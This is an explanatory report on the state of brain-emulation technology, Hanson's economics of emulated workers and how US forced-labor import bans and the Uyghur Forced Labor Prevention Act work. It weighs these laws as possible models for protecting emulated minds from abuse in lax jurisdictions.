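# Forced-labor import bans and supply-chain laws as models for protecting emulated minds

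## What are emulated workers, and why would their treatment depend on where they run?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would map one person's brain in fine detail, work out how its cells behave, and run the result as a program. If the copy were good enough, the program would think and act as that person does and could do that person's job. An emulated worker, or emulation for short, is such a program that works for somebody. Nobody has built one or knows whether it would be conscious. The case for protecting emulations rests on the assumption that they would be.

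An emulation could run in a data center in one country and keep accounts or draft contracts for clients in another, who would see only the finished work. The country with the data center would decide whether an owner may punish the emulation, delete it or copy it against its will. The clients' governments have no authority there, but they have some over what their own companies buy. Several countries already use that authority to protect human workers abroad, by banning imports made with forced labor or by requiring large companies to look for abuse among their suppliers.

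### From a brain to a program

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the economics of emulation in more detail than most. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he breaks the process into steps:

1. Scan a particular human brain at high spatial and chemical resolution.
2. For each type of brain cell, build a mathematical model of how incoming signals change the cell's internal state and its output.
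3. Combine the scan and the cell models into one program, and connect it to artificial eyes, ears and hands.

Hanson argues that if the scan and the cell models are good enough, the emulation must respond as the original brain would, and it could argue just as well that it is conscious.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most recent broad review of the field, describes how scanning works at present. The process destroys the brain. After death, a laboratory fixes the tissue chemically, cuts it into sections tens of nanometers thick and images each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and at how many contact points (synapses).

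A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but it leaves out much of the information that cell models require. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that it omits how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, and the electrical properties of the neurons. Synapses that look alike can behave differently. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose training a machine-learning system to predict a cell's behavior from images that also show its molecules. Training it would require activity measurements and molecularly detailed images of the same tissue, and no standardized datasets of that kind exist yet.

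The review also distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the person would either remember the event or say that it couldn't. A chatbot that imitates an accountant is therefore not an emulation of that accountant, even if it does the bookkeeping well.

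### The state of the technology

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with roughly 140,000. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 percent of the whole. Automated tracing found around 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully checked 104 of those in the original release.

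The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to check than those of a fish larva.

Even the fruit fly, whose brain has been mapped, has not yet been emulated. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and released a video of a virtual insect walking toward food, grooming itself and eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain in the demonstration was mainly a 2024 model whose first author, Philip Shiu, also worked on Eon's fly. That model gives every neuron the same electrical parameters and sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When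 the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They also tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held while others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

The walking came from existing controllers, trained to imitate a walking fly, which Eon steered with a handful of signals from the brain model. Eon chose by hand how strongly each signal would affect the body, and it describes the simulated vision as "somewhat 'decorative'", with little influence on behavior. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body with walking built in can make almost any input look like fly behavior, even the output of a random number generator. The objection seems right, and Eon concedes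 most of it in its list of limitations.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than the missing data. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The researchers derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show individual synapses, and their program regenerates connections by rule instead of storing a measured set. The model has as many neurons as a human brain, but it does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

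Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. A co-author of the 2025 review writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that people alive today could plausibly see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades rather than the next few years. Both forecasts come from people who work on the problem and want it solved. The best human sample covers less than a millionth of a brain, and even a complete one would not supply the cell models.

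### Why wages would fall toward the cost of hardware

Hanson's analysis of what would happen if emulations arrived starts from the fact that software is cheap to copy. A law firm has to train human lawyers one at a time, but somebody could train one excellent emulated lawyer and make a billion equally good copies. Workers would no longer be scarce in any occupation where even one suitable person had agreed to a scan.

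In Gizmodo's interview Hanson gives the resulting wage as a sum:

*wage = cost of the hardware that runs the emulation + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job*

If training an emulation costs $1 million and the firm makes a million copies, training adds one dollar to the cost of each. The extra pay stays small too, because an emulation that demands more must compete with others that have the same skill. Most of the remaining cost is hardware, so wages settle near the cost of running an emulation. If hardware is cheap, those wages are far below what a human needs to live on.

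The same pressure applies to working time. Hanson compares an emulation that works eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy that works eight hours and then ends. The copy needs a third as much hardware per hour of work, and he expects this saving to lead to most emulated workers being short-lived copies.

Hanson argued that employers would want emulations because ordinary artificial intelligence was progressing too slowly to do the work instead. Veteran researchers had told him that their subfields had covered five to ten percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implies two to four centuries for the whole. Few people in the field would give that estimate now. If AI systems come to do most jobs more cheaply than emulations could, much of the commercial demand for emulated workers will disappear, along with much of the mistreatment that demand would cause. The wage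 argument therefore applies only to the work that emulations still do best.

### How costly rules lose business

If hardware is nearly the whole cost of an emulation, a protection that takes up hardware time raises the price of the emulation's work almost in proportion. On Hanson's figures, a jurisdiction that required sixteen hours of rest for every eight of work would roughly triple the cost of an hour's work, compared with a place that let owners end each copy after its shift. Slowing the emulation down while it rests wouldn't reduce the cost, because in Hanson's account running a mind twice as fast costs twice as much, so an hour of experienced rest costs the same at any speed.

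Hanson expects emulation businesses to move away from places that regulate them. He grants that a minimum wage could raise pay where it applied, but thinks it would handicap the jurisdiction that passed it. He also thinks that employers would evade it by running hidden copies unless enforcement was draconian, and that high wages tempt employers to enslave workers. He believes an emulation economy might double in size every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so a country that spent the year deliberating would end up tiny next to a rival that had started at once. If most countries were cautious about the first emulations, he says, the few that were not would soon dominate the world.

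Hanson assumes light regulation partly because it is easier to analyze, and he presents the result as a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes. He explains why sellers would move to a lax jurisdiction, meaning a state that does not protect emulations or does not enforce the protections it has, but he takes for granted that customers elsewhere will remain free to buy from them. Early on, most of those customers would presumably be in ordinary human countries, whose governments could tell them to stop. Those governments would lose leverage if the lax jurisdictions grew rich enough to live off trade with one another.

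In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, the philosopher Bradford Saad raises a similar worry about digital minds in general, by which he means AI systems that matter morally for their own sake because of their mental capacities. Emulations would qualify if they were conscious. Saad argues that where protections for such minds are costly, competition between developers will erode them over time. A developer might prefer to treat digital minds well if its rivals did the same, but have no way to be sure that they would. Saad expects most customers to ignore the welfare of digital minds when they buy, so they would not correct the problem, and prices would not reflect the harm. He does not claim that any of his ten arguments settles the case for regulation.

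He proposes that governments impose costs on developers that skip the protections, and enforce agreements among those that want them. This works where one government has authority over all the competitors. But if competitors can choose which government they operate under, states face the same problem that Hanson describes for companies.

### What mistreatment could mean

In Hanson's account, emulations in virtual offices need never feel pain, hunger or disease, and pleasant surroundings would cost little compared with the hardware. Abuse would therefore look different. Human workers often get hurt because safety costs money, but if an emulation were in physical pain, it would usually be because someone had deliberately caused it.

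If emulations are conscious, punishment is the clearest wrong they could suffer. An owner could inflict pain or isolation to make an emulation work, and Hanson foresees thieves who torture a stolen copy for its secrets or enslave it to compete with its original. Speed would make this worse, because he thinks a typical office emulation might run a thousand times faster than a human being. At that speed, a twelve-hour punishment would feel like 500 days.

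Deletion is much more contested. People who care mainly that a person's memories and character continue in some copy may see the end of an eight-hour copy as the loss of a day's memories, while people who regard every running copy as a separate individual will see it as a death. Hanson expects emulations to choose such short lives voluntarily. Saad lists "wrongful destruction" among the wrongs that digital minds might suffer, a term that leaves open when destruction is wrongful. The *threat* of deletion is an easier case, because an emulation that dreads deletion will obey the threat whichever view is correct.

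Copying an emulation looks like theft when the original has refused. But Hanson also expects some emulations to offer themselves to everyone, free to copy and ready for any task. Each copy would remember agreeing. It is unclear whether that agreement binds the copy, which now has to do the work. The question is even harder if the owner can alter the emulation's mind until it wants the job.

An emulated worker could go without rest in two ways. An emulation that runs without a break would tire as the scanned person would, which resembles ordinary overwork. A copy that starts fresh and is deleted after eight hours never gets tired, so any complaint on its behalf is about the deletion.

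The remaining issue is whether an emulation can quit. It would still need hardware to run on, whereas a human worker who quits keeps their body. If its wages have only just covered the rent on that hardware, quitting may mean being switched off. Hanson suggests that emulations could retire cheaply by running very slowly. Whether an employer or a state would owe them that retirement is disputable, as is what is owed to human workers who lose their jobs.

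### Forced labor and the two kinds of law

The standard legal definition of forced labor comes from the International Labour Organization's 1930 convention. It covers work or service that a person has not volunteered for and performs under threat of any penalty. Exceptions include compulsory military service, emergencies and some prison labor. Low pay or economic need alone does not meet the definition. Work that a person freely agreed to do can still be forced labor if they cannot later leave.

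Setting aside whether an emulation counts as a person in law, the definition would cover an owner who extracts work by punishment or threats of deletion, including one who steals a copy and coerces it. It fits the disputed cases badly. A willing eight-hour copy faces no penalty for refusing, if it really can refuse. The convention does not cover economic pressure, such as that on an emulation that works because it can't otherwise pay for its hardware, yet that emulation would face deletion if it quit, just as it might under a coercive owner.

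Governments that object to forced labor abroad have two main tools. An import ban keeps a product out of a market because of how the people who made it were treated. Under the US Tariff Act of 1930, for example, customs officers can hold a shipment of rubber gloves at the port when evidence reasonably indicates forced labor at the factory. A due diligence law makes a company look for abuses among its suppliers and act on what it finds. A 2017 French law requires the country's largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses in their supply chains. Under that law, a company could keep buying the gloves while it pressed the factory to return its workers' passports, but it would answer to a French court if it neglected its plan.

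Forced-labor import bans and supply-chain laws might matter for emulations because neither needs the consent of the country where the abuse happens. A treaty that bound every state would remove the advantage of lax jurisdictions, but every state would have to sign it and somebody would have to enforce it. A law on buyers needs only a market that sellers want to reach. The question is whether such laws can protect workers whom the seller's own state does not protect, without a world authority to enforce them.

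## How does the US ban on goods made with forced labor work?

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports of goods "mined, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part" in a foreign country by convict labor, forced labor, or indentured labor under penal sanctions (contract work that a person can be punished for leaving). Its definition of forced labor closely follows the International Labour Organization's. The statute sets no minimum for "in part", so even one component made with forced labor can keep out the finished product. The ban applies even if the work was legal where it was done.

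U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) enforces the ban mainly through withhold release orders, which instruct its officers to detain named goods. It had 58 of these orders in force in June 2026 (CBP, *CBP issues 2 Withhold Release Orders on Needle Craft and Casual Wear*, 2026). Under a newer law, CBP treats goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang as products of forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise, so it does not have to build a case against each producer.

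### From convict-made goods to forced labor

In 1890, Congress first banned imports of goods manufactured by convicts, according to Human Trafficking Search's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor*. In 1930, it extended the ban to forced and indentured labor and to all products, including those from mines and plantations.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026), Congress passed the ban mainly to protect American workers from competition with forced labor abroad. Some members raised humanitarian objections, but Congress gave more weight to consumers' access to coffee, tea and rubber, which often came from forced labor.

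Congress therefore added an exception for goods that the United States did not produce in large enough quantities to meet its "consumptive demands", a phrase still in the U.S. Code's *Convict-made goods; importation prohibited* (2013). For example, importers could bring in coffee picked by forced labor because American farms grew very little coffee. Read literally, the exception covered goods made with forced or indentured labor but not convict-made goods, although CBP later described it as covering all three.

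The exception grew on its own as manufacturing moved abroad, because products no longer made in American factories were in short domestic supply. In 2000 Congress amended the section to make clear that it covered forced child labor. Even so, customs officers stopped no products under Section 307 between 2000 and 2015.

Congress then passed a trade enforcement law that repealed the exception. The president signed it on February 24, 2016, and the repeal took effect on March 10, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Merchandise Produced by Convict, Forced, or Indentured Labor* (2017). Since then, CBP has blocked more products than it and its predecessors had in the previous 85 years. The agency also still objects to forced labor on competitive grounds. When it acted against the Taiwanese bicycle maker Giant in 2025, it accused the company of undercutting American business by millions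 of dollars, according to Cycling Weekly's *Giant CEO meets with US customs officials*.

A state might ban emulated work for the same mixture of reasons, since its own workers would be competing with emulations. It should leave out the exception for anything in short domestic supply, because if emulations came to do work that nobody in its own market could match, the exception would let that work in.

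### From a complaint to an order

Anyone can start a case. Customs officers who suspect forced labor must report it, and outsiders may. Under the regulation, which LegalFix's *Findings of Commissioner of CBP* reproduces, an outsider's complaint needs three things:

- the reasons for the suspicion
- a detailed description or a sample of the goods
- whatever facts the person can obtain about how the goods were made

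If a complaint is incomplete, the port director returns it with written advice. If it is complete, the director forwards it to the Commissioner of CBP within ten days. The Commissioner then starts whatever investigation seems warranted and considers statements from foreign producers, importers and their American competitors.

The Commissioner can issue an order only if information "reasonably but not conclusively" indicates that the goods were made with forced labor and are reaching the United States or probably will. In June 2026 CBP published new guidance for importers, the first to cover all its forced-labor powers in one document. In *New Compliance Tools*, McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026) summarize the guidance's standard as "reasonable suspicion", which is a low standard in American law, below the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

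CBP bases its suspicion of forced labor on the International Labour Organization's eleven indicators, such as confiscated passports or unpaid wages. A factory can show one of these warning signs, such as excessive overtime, without using forced labor, so CBP has to judge whether the facts together suggest that people are working involuntarily and under threat.

The Giant case began in June 2024, when a Danish journalist reported that migrant workers in the company's supply chain had paid high fees to labor brokers and fallen into debt bondage, meaning they had to keep working to pay off what they owed. *捷安特遭美暫扣令* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, describes an inquiry into what happened next by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. According to the inquiry, the labor ministry passed the story to the city of Taichung, where inspectors gave migrant workers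 a questionnaire. The workers answered that there was no problem, and the inspectors, who did not look at pay slips or brokers' contracts, concluded that Giant had broken no law. Meanwhile, a government hotline had taken 49 cases from migrant workers under Giant and its brokers.

On September 24, 2025, CBP ordered every US port to detain bicycles, parts and accessories that Giant had made in Taiwan, as it announced in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Withhold Release Order (WRO) on bicycles, bicycle parts, and accessories* (2025). It cited five indicators, which Yerokun (2025), in *CBP Issues Withhold Release Order On Giant Manufacturing Co. LTD*, lists:

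- abuse of vulnerability
- abusive working and living conditions
- debt bondage
- withholding of wages
- excessive overtime

The notice to importers did not describe the evidence. U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave more detail in June 2026, when it issued an order against Serbia Zijin, a copper producer in Serbia. The agency said it had relied on worker statements, photographs, focus-group notes, screenshots of text messages, reports by non-governmental organizations, news coverage and academic research. None of this evidence has to come from the company or from the government of the country where it operates.

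Taiwan's rules had allowed much of what CBP objected to. Brokers there may legally deduct a monthly service fee of NT$1,500 to 1,800 from a migrant worker's wages, and one member of the Control Yuan said Giant was a model employer by domestic standards. CBP could act anyway, and a country that banned imports made by mistreated emulations would have to do the same wherever that mistreatment was legal.

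### What an importer can do

An order takes effect immediately. Diaz Trade Law (2026) warns importers to expect no notice or grace period, although members of a voluntary customs security program now get 48 hours' warning. Once CBP detains a shipment, the importer has three months to export it, destroy it or show that it is admissible.

The eCFR regulation *Proof of admissibility* requires two documents. The foreign seller or owner must sign a certificate that identifies the goods and their maker and declares that no forced labor was used at any stage of their production. The final recipient of the shipment must submit a statement describing "every reasonable effort" made to trace the goods and each of their components and to find out what kind of labor produced them.

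McAllister and colleagues read the 2026 guidance as meaning that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is now unlikely to accept affidavits, redacted or untranslated records, or incomplete information about a supplier's own suppliers. CBP expects invoices, production records and transport documents for the whole supply chain. Since January 2026, it has required importers to submit them through an online portal.

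An importer can get a shipment released in two ways. It can show that the order does not cover the goods, for example because the bicycles came from Giant's factory in Vietnam. Or it can accept that the order covers them and prove that nobody used forced labor to make them. Ignorance of the abuse is no defense, because CBP holds importers strictly liable for what their suppliers do, according to Crowell & Moring's *CBP Issues First Comprehensive Guide to Modifying a Withhold Release Order (WRO)* (2025). CBP can also demand goods back after they have passed through the port, and an importer that fails to return them may owe three times their value, according to Green Worldwide's *CBP RELEASES NEW FORCED LABOR ENFORCEMENT GUIDANCE FOR IMPORTERS* (2026).

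Giant said it immediately stopped or diverted all shipments from its Taiwanese factories to the United States, so nothing got stuck in customs and it never had to argue about a particular shipment. Its plants in Vietnam, China, the Netherlands and Hungary can still supply American shops, but dealers told Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, for *Experts* (2026), that they could not get the more expensive carbon-fiber models or some mid-priced aluminum ones. An order can therefore keep a factory's goods out of the American market even if customs never detains a shipment.

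### How an order becomes a Finding, and how it ends

Once CBP has probable cause to believe that forced labor produced the goods, it can issue a formal determination called a Finding. According to Green Worldwide, this also requires the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. CBP publishes the Finding in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and may then seize shipments. The importer can no longer send them to another country, and generally has 30 days after a seizure to petition for the goods.

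CBP can issue a Finding without first issuing an order, as it did in late 2024 against a Chinese-owned producer in the Dominican Republic (Bell, 2024, *CBP Issues Forced Labor finding on products from the Dominican Republic*). But Findings are rare. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News counted 27 orders since 2020, of which two had become Findings by August 2026. CBP had lifted or modified another eight, after 29 months on average, and 17 were still in force.

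To get an order lifted, the producer petitions CBP with evidence that it no longer uses forced labor. It doesn't have to disprove the original accusation. Crowell & Moring describe outside audits as essential to a petition. The process can be slow even when it succeeds. CBP issued an order against the Malaysian palm oil company FGV in September 2020, citing all eleven indicators of forced labor, and did not modify it until January 2026, once satisfied that FGV had made the required corrections. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *CBP modifies Withhold Release Order on FGV Holdings Berhad in Malaysia* (2026) gives the dates.

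Giant had started to change its recruitment practices before the order. It told CBP that it had charged newly hired migrant workers no recruitment fees since January 2025. It later repaid fees to existing workers, and those who had been there longest got back an average of NT$400,000 to 500,000 each (very roughly US$15,000), according to the Control Yuan's inquiry. The company also appointed an independent auditor. It had assumed that the government hotline would meet CBP's demand for an independent complaints channel, but the hotline only receives complaints and passes them on. Early in 2026 Giant announced that the case had "entered its final stage", but the order was still in force in August.

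CBP publishes little about how it makes these decisions. Advocacy groups told Congress's researchers that it is unclear how much evidence a complaint needs. Political influence is another worry. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reports that in early 2025 CBP lifted a three-year-old order on a Dominican sugar plantation whose owner had spent millions on lobbying and given $1 million to a political committee that supports President Trump. Outsiders can't tell whether the money had any effect because CBP discloses so little.

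### What the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act changes

Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in 2021 in response to systematic forced labor among Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The Act builds on Section 307 by adding a rebuttable presumption. CBP must treat goods as products of forced labor, and refuse them entry, if any part of them comes from Xinjiang or from a firm on the Entity List. A task force of several US agencies keeps that list, which named nearly 150 Chinese firms by March 2026. The presumption has applied since June 21, 2022, and it follows materials across borders. A shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton falls under it, because, as JD Supra notes, goods from other countries count if they contain Xinjiang components. (Congress has set up a similar presumption for goods made by North Koreans.)

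An importer whose goods CBP has stopped can argue that the Act does not apply. CBP examines this claim in what it calls an applicability review. The shirt's importer would trace the cotton back through the sewing factory, the mill and the spinner to a field in, say, Texas. The importer has to prove only where the shirt and its materials came from, not how the workers in Texas were treated.

The importer's other option is to concede the link to Xinjiang and try to rebut the presumption, in what CBP calls an exception review. This requires "clear and convincing evidence" that there was no forced labor, a standard that American courts place above "more likely than not" and below "beyond a reasonable doubt". The importer must also have followed the task force's enforcement strategy in full. It would have to show that the people who picked the cotton, and those at every later stage, worked freely.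 McAllister and colleagues warn that a gap in one supplier's records can undermine the whole request.

Importers usually have a better chance of proving where goods came from than of proving that no forced labor was used. Field, mill and shipping records can establish where cotton grew, and CBP can check the claim with isotopic testing, which compares a material's chemical signature with that of the region it supposedly came from. No laboratory test can show whether a worker was free to leave, and a worker who is not free may be afraid to tell an auditor.

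The solar manufacturer TOYO announced in 2026 that CBP had cleared solar cells from its Ethiopian factory after reviewing records of where the polysilicon and wafers came from. *US Customs clears TOYO solar cells from Ethiopia*, a UA.News report on the announcement, does not name the law CBP applied, but questions about the source of polysilicon are typical of cases under the Act.

The importer's deadline depends on how sure CBP is of the link. If CBP only suspects a link, it may detain the goods, and under the 2026 guidance the importer has 30 days to make either argument. CBP may grant up to two extensions, totaling 90 days. If CBP has determined that the goods come from Xinjiang or a listed firm, it excludes them outright, and the importer has 180 days to export them, destroy them or file a protest with evidence.

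### Who must prove what

| | Withhold release order | Finding | Uyghur Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What CBP needs | Reasonable suspicion of forced labor | Probable cause of forced labor | A suspected or confirmed link to Xinjiang or a listed firm |
| What the importer can prove | The order does not cover the goods, or no forced labor went into them | No forced labor went into the goods | The goods have no such link, or clear and convincing evidence shows no forced labor |
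| Time to respond | Three months | 30 days | 30 days after detention, with possible extensions; 180 days after exclusion |
| What happens to the goods | CBP detains them; the importer may export them | CBP may seize them; the importer may not export them | CBP detains or excludes them; the importer may export them |

The importer can bear the burden of proof under an ordinary order as well as under the Uyghur Act. Mondaq's *CBP Issues Two New WROs Against Jordan Garment Factories* (2026) notes that CBP's threshold for issuing an order is low, and that the burden then shifts to the importer. Before it can issue an order, CBP usually has to learn how a particular producer treats its workers. Under the Act, it only has to find out where the goods came from, because Congress has already settled the question of how workers are treated for a whole region.

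Investigating producers one by one takes a lot of staff, and in 2020 CBP told government auditors that staff shortages had led it to drop some investigations. This approach also lets an abusive factory keep selling to Americans until someone complains and CBP finds the complaint credible. The presumption, by contrast, shuts Xinjiang workshops out of the American market even if all their staff work there by choice. Industry groups have warned Congress that broad orders deter legitimate business and can make vulnerable workers poorer. Supporters of region-wide bans answer that supply chains are too complex to trace goods to individual factories. CBP has moved toward this approach since 2018 by issuing some orders against whole categories of goods or whole regions.

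The case for a presumption looks stronger for emulations than for human workers. CBP's cases rely heavily on what workers tell outsiders. Migrant workers in Serbia could send text messages, but an owner who controlled all of an emulation's connections could stop it from contacting anyone. Under a law like Section 307, there might then never be a complaint, let alone an order. If a government presumed that all emulated work from a lax jurisdiction was the product of mistreatment, it could act without hearing from the emulations.

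The fairness of the presumption would depend on how well sellers could rebut it. A seller would have to show that the emulation ran somewhere else, or that it ran in the lax jurisdiction and its owner treated it well. If good treatment were impossible to prove, the ban would shut out the work of well-treated emulations along with that of abused ones, and an owner who stayed in the lax jurisdiction would have no commercial reason to treat emulations better.

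## What has US enforcement stopped, and how do sellers get around it?

By the end of July 2026, CBP had refused entry to more than 24,300 shipments, worth nearly $1 billion, under the Uyghur Act, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2026). Kelley Drye's *U.S. Government Announces Largest Expansion Of The UFLPA Entity List In History* (2026) puts the value of all detained shipments at roughly $4 billion. Most of the difference is solar equipment that CBP held and later released.

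The Act has kept Xinjiang materials out of much of what Americans buy. It has had less effect on how much Xinjiang sells, because suppliers can send goods made without those materials to the United States and sell the rest elsewhere.

### What CBP has stopped

CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026) announced a new method for the figures on the agency's online dashboard. The new method counts every import transaction as a separate shipment and produces much higher counts. CBP no longer updates the older series, which shows just over 18,000 shipments stopped from June 2022 to the end of 2025. Under the new method, CBP stopped 17,651 shipments in the nineteen months from October 2024 to April 2026. Comparisons over time therefore work only within one series.

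The old series covers a longer period. The 2022 and 2023 figures below are differences between running totals in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Sees Recent Increase* and Ropes & Gray's *Updated Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Stats Released*. The 2024 figure is calculated from a monthly average that a CBP spokesperson gave for The Capitol Forum's *Trump’s U.S. Customs and Border Protection Has Dramatically Reduced Policing* (2025), and the 2025 figure is from Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

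| Fiscal year | Shipments stopped (old count) |
|---|---|
| 2022, from June 21 | about 1,500 |
| 2023, through August | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | about 4,600 |
| 2025 | about 7,300 |

CBP was slow to decide the first cases. By spring 2023, half of the shipments it had stopped were still pending. By August of that year, it had released 2,033 of 5,346 and denied 2,325. Releases have since become much rarer, and about 6.5 percent of the shipments stopped in fiscal 2025 got through. McAllister and colleagues, using the new count, report that CBP denied 10,959 of 17,651 shipments, or 62 percent, from October 2024 to April 2026, the latest period with detailed figures.

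CBP may deny a shipment only because one supplier's records were missing, so a denial does not prove that the goods came from Xinjiang. The importer usually pays for storage throughout the dispute, and CBP may demand a bond of three times the value of the goods, according to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook* (2026). Abandoning a cheap shipment can therefore cost less than winning its release, which may partly explain why releases became rarer as CBP turned to cheaper goods.

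A release is also hard to interpret because the dashboard does not show whether the importer won an applicability review (on where the goods came from) or an exception review (on how the workers were treated). The law's sponsors complained about unreported applicability reviews in a 2023 letter covered by Just Style. Mondaq's *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy* suggests that high release rates in earlier years may mean CBP lacked the staff to hold importers to the "clear and convincing" standard, but that standard applies only to exception reviews.

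The dashboard leaves out the withhold release orders that CBP issues against producers elsewhere. CBP issued two in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026.

### Why the value fell while the counts stayed high

On the new count, the value of stopped shipments fell from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025, Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026. On the old count, CBP stopped goods worth $303.4 million in the last three months of 2022. That figure had fallen to $69.16 million in the last three months of 2025, according to *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026).

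Solar equipment, which is expensive, explains much of this. Groom found that the customs category covering solar panels and cells made up 82 percent of the value of everything CBP had stopped since 2022. The agency has since widened its attention to cheaper goods, such as automotive castings. Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises importers, counts about 900 detentions a month, a rate that has stayed fairly steady across the fiscal years. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the average stopped shipment was worth only about $16,700.

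The fall in value overstates any fall in the amount of forced-labor goods that CBP kept out, because the agency eventually released about $2.5 billion of the solar equipment it had stopped, more than 79 percent by value. The detentions still led solar companies to furlough workers and delay projects while they waited for panels.

The record count for fiscal 2025 is misleading too. CBP made 4,255 of that year's roughly 7,300 stops in December, January and February, when companies were rushing to import goods ahead of new tariffs. The Capitol Forum's monthly figures for the following spring are much lower.

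### The Entity List stalls, then grows

The task force that keeps the Entity List added 144 firms in the law's first three years, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress gave CBP $99.4 million to enforce the Act in fiscal 2022 but gave the task force no money, so its member agencies had to staff it themselves.

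In 2024 the task force updated the list every two months on average. In January 2025 it added 37 firms, many of them in the mining and processing of critical minerals, and then made no updates for more than eighteen months. The Biden administration had left its successors many other firms to consider adding, according to The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved The Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* (2026).

The pause ended with the largest single expansion in the list's history. On August 3, 2026, the presumption of forced labor took effect for another 43 firms, bringing the total to 187. Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026) places them in the aluminum, apparel, copper, cotton and tomato industries.

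In late October the government added the genetics companies BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and Shenzhen BGI Technology to its import-ban list, bringing the total to 190. DHS alleges that the companies' genetic testing helps Xinjiang's authorities monitor minorities and recruit them for forced labor. BGI and MGI deny any involvement in forced labor, according to The Straits Times' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese genomics companies*. BGI also said that American sales were a very small part of its business and that it expected no material effect. If so, the listing gives it little commercial reason to change.

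### Did enforcement weaken?

Enforcement may have slowed in spring 2025. On the old count, CBP stopped fewer than 200 shipments in each of April, May and July, after averaging 365 a month from January 2023 to September 2024. Shawn Bhimani, who researches forced labor in supply chains at Northeastern University, told The Capitol Forum that the agency had put tariff enforcement first. CBP originally listed the July figure on its dashboard as 14. It changed the figure to 184 after the outlet asked about it, and did not explain why.

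CBP replied that its numbers change with trade patterns and that it averaged 565 detentions a month in fiscal 2025, up from 383 the year before. That average includes the winter surge, however. Imports from China fell after the April tariffs, but combined imports from China and five countries through which goods made by Uyghurs often arrive stayed level. The Capitol Forum concludes that the supply of barred goods had probably not shrunk. In a December letter to DHS, two members of Congress, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025), likewise saw no evidence that barred shipments had slowed. The import figures are suggestive, but total imports could hold steady while the share containing Xinjiang materials fell.

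CSIS presents evidence that the share did fall in several industries:

- **Flooring:** in March 2023, CBP began detaining vinyl flooring that it suspected of containing plastic from Xinjiang. Vinyl flooring imports fell 48 percent year on year, and American companies looked for other suppliers.
- **Cotton:** Xinjiang grows more than 90 percent of China's cotton. A University of Delaware study found that US imports of cotton clothing from China declined in the Act's first two years, while American cotton exports to China, Vietnam and Bangladesh rose.
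- **Tomatoes:** the BBC tested tomato paste labeled as Italian in three markets. It found Chinese tomatoes in some of the paste sold in Britain and the European Union, but in none of the packages it tested from American shops.

Laura Murphy, who led the CSIS review, previously worked on enforcing the Act at DHS and may be inclined to judge it favorably, but some of her evidence comes from sources with reason to play down its effects. In March 2025 Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary called American sanctions "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development." Operating income at the region's state-owned plastics producer fell 18 percent in 2022, 28 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024.

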